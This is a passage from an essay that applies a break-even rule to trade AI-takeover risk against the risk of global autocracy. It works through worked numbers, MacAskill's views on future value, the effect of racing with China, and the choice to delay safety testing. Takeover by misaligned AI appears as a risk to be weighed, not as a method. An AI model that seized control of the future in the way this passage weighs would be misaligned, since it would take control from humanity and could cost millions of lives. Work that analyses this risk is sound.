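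The autocracy's score also has to average over the rulers who might take charge. A 70% chance of a light-touch ruler at 0.8 and a 30% chance of a repressive one at −0.5 gives an average of 0.41, and a limit of 5.9 points. Very bad rulers can matter even if they are unlikely. With a 99% chance of 0.8 and a 1% chance of a ruler whose torture chambers lower the score to −30, the average is 0.49.

Often a rough score is enough. If a policy would remove 10 percentage points of autocracy risk and add 5 points of takeover risk, and a takeover is worth nothing, the choice depends only on whether the autocracy is more or less than half as good as the free future.

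### Counting future people

Counting future people doesn't by itself lower the autocracy's score. If an autocracy and a free society would have the same population, and the autocrat's subjects would always be 80% as well off, then *a* is 0.8 whether that population is eight billion or eight trillion. The score falls if the free society would keep growing or improving while the autocracy stood still.

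OscarD expects something like this. He thinks the gap between a pretty good future and an excellent one could be enormous if civilisation spread across the universe. For example, the future might contain vast numbers of digital minds, so a ruling culture that cared about nonhumans could do far more good than one that didn't. He doesn't blame Chinese culture for the party's shortcomings, since Taiwan shares much of that culture and does much better on pluralism and new moral ideas.

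MacAskill suspects that even free societies would miss most of what is possible. He puts humanity's chance of surviving this century above 80%, but expects a surviving future to be less than 10% as good as the best feasible one. If the figures were exactly 80% and 10%, raising the quality of surviving futures from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing every threat to survival.

MacAskill and Moorhouse use a simple model to explain how a pleasant future could score so low. Suppose a future's value is the product of five independent features, such as happiness, diversity and freedom, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average feature scores 0.5, but the average future scores only about 0.03, because one low score is enough to make the whole product low. The model may be too harsh, since many people would say that a very happy world with little diversity still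 has most of the value it could have. Size can have a similar effect. If more happy people make a better world, a future confined to the solar system could be worth less than a billionth of one that filled a galaxy.

An autocracy has extra ways to fall short on this scale, and its score can drop towards zero even if every citizen lives well. MacAskill points out that a dictator need never hear arguments against his moral views, so he is less likely to improve them. People with different values would also lose the chance to bargain. In a free society, for instance, those who want Earth left wild might trade their claims on distant stars to people who want to settle them. A dictator who cared about neither goal could ignore both groups. MacAskill expects a ruler with such technology to design people who approve of him, so his subjects might not mind.

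However, MacAskill gives a score of 1 to the best feasible future, while the break-even rule gives it to the free future with aligned AI, which might also fall far short of the best. The rule depends on how the two shortfalls compare. Suppose the free future reaches 10% of the best and a takeover is worth nothing. If the autocracy reaches 1%, *a* is 0.1 and the limit is 9 points. If it reaches 8%, *a* is 0.8 and the limit is again 2 points. So a reader could accept everything in *Better Futures* about how hard the best futures are to reach and still think it matters little who rules.

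A takeover may not be worth exactly zero in the long run either. MacAskill notes that the AI systems would probably build their own civilisation, so anyone who thinks a takeover is bad for the long-term future must believe that this civilisation would be worse than a human one. The exact value of a takeover hardly affects the limit when both scores are low. With *a* at 0.1 and *m* at 0.05, the limit is 9.5 points. As both scores approach zero, it approaches 10, which is the limit for people who think autocracy and takeover are equally bad.

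### Lost potential and bad lives

A future may score near zero because it falls far short of its potential, even if the people in it live well. Suppose an autocrat ruled a trillion people as healthy and content as the ninety-year-old woman, and a free society would have grown to 100 trillion such people. Someone who adds up everyone's wellbeing would score the autocracy at 0.01. A state where happiness barely outweighed terror could get the same score, though most people would much rather be born into the first state.

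The difference matters because people alive now would bear the takeover risk. If a takeover kills half of humanity, adding 9 percentage points of risk means about 360 million more deaths on average, compared with 80 million for 2 points. Someone who counts only people alive today, and scores a light-touch autocracy at 0.8 and a takeover at 0.4, should accept no more than 3.3 points. A policy that added 9 points for the sake of a greater future would therefore leave people alive today worse off on average, and they might reasonably object.

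MacAskill and Moorhouse say that if the best futures are hard to reach, people should hope for a 60–40 gamble between a near-best future and extinction rather than the certainty of many futures that would seem truly wonderful. But they add that taking such a gamble may still be very wrong, because it imposes large risks on other people. MacAskill also says that special obligations to people alive today generally favour work on survival. Someone who accepts either point could score an autocracy at 0.1 and still refuse to add anywhere near 9 points of takeover risk.

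### What an action would change

Published estimates of AI risk are little help in estimating *p*. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) collects several, including a 20% chance of catastrophe from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and 10–25% from Dario Amodei. These estimates cover total risk, but the rule uses only the risk that one particular decision would add.

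Estimates of *q* may be weaker still. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a 2025 post on Astral Codex Ten, describes a Chinese strategy of accepting a lag in AI models for about ten years while catching up on chips. If that is right, a few months of American safety tests would hardly affect who dominates, though by November 2026 some commentators were measuring the gap in weeks. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, calls the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated" and asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. If skipping the tests cut the chance of autocracy by only 1 percentage point, someone who scored the autocracy at 0.8 should accept at most 0.2 percentage points of takeover risk in exchange.

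An action may also lower both risks, which makes it worth taking if both scores are below 1. OscarD thinks keeping China from leading might do this. He expects that a Chinese lead would be narrow, with both countries racing recklessly, and he thinks fewer people in China deeply understand the risks from misaligned AI. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win the AI race?* attributed about two-fifths of the harm of a Chinese victory to extra takeover risk and the rest to a worse long-term future.

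Joseph Chu, replying to OscarD, cited the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Hinton had met a member of China's Politburo and thought China was more likely than the United States to act on the danger. OscarD himself notes that a centralised Chinese project might involve less internal racing, and he doubts the United States would use a large lead to improve safety.

Racing could also raise the risk of autocracy at home. MacAskill warns that even democracies could become autocratic, especially if a single project controls superintelligence. Suppose a crash programme cut the chance of a Chinese autocrat by 10 percentage points but raised the chance of an American one by 4. Then *q* is 6, and the limits for scores of 0.8 and 0.1 fall to 1.2 and 5.4 points.

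Avoiding autocracy might not lead to the free, aligned future either. Wei Dai doubts that Western government would survive the arrival of advanced AI, wherever it was built. If the alternative to autocracy scored only 0.9, someone who gave the autocracy 0.8 should accept at most 1.1 points of takeover risk instead of 2. For someone who gave it 0.1, the limit would fall only slightly, to 8.9.

### Delay as a third choice

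The rule works in reverse for a company that could run three more months of tests. Suppose the tests would cut the risk of takeover by 3 percentage points but raise the chance of autocracy by 5. If the autocracy is valued at 0.8 and a takeover at 0, the delay gains 3 points of expected value and loses 1, so it is clearly worthwhile. If the autocracy is valued at 0.1, the delay loses 4.5 points, more than it gains, and the company should proceed without the tests.

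Governments can also slow down together. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk without giving up the American lead. He wanted democracies to coordinate first, then seek whatever agreement with authoritarian governments they could verify.

Amodei's follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because developers can change the odds. He still opposes a pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build AI first. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The company will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, though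 Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Critics such as Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, think slowing down helps China.

MacAskill is cautiously hopeful about an agreement. Leaders who are already powerful have little reason to gamble on a new world order, and each country would probably notice if the other sped up. But either might break the agreement if it expected to win. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) works through an example in which racing carries a 10% chance of doom and winning is worth 1.5 times as much as keeping the agreement. If losing and doom are both worth nothing, a country needs a 74% chance of winning for breaking the agreement to be worthwhile, since 0.9 × 0.74 × 1.5 is about 1, the value of keeping the agreement. If winning is worth twice as much as the agreement, a 56% chance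 is enough.
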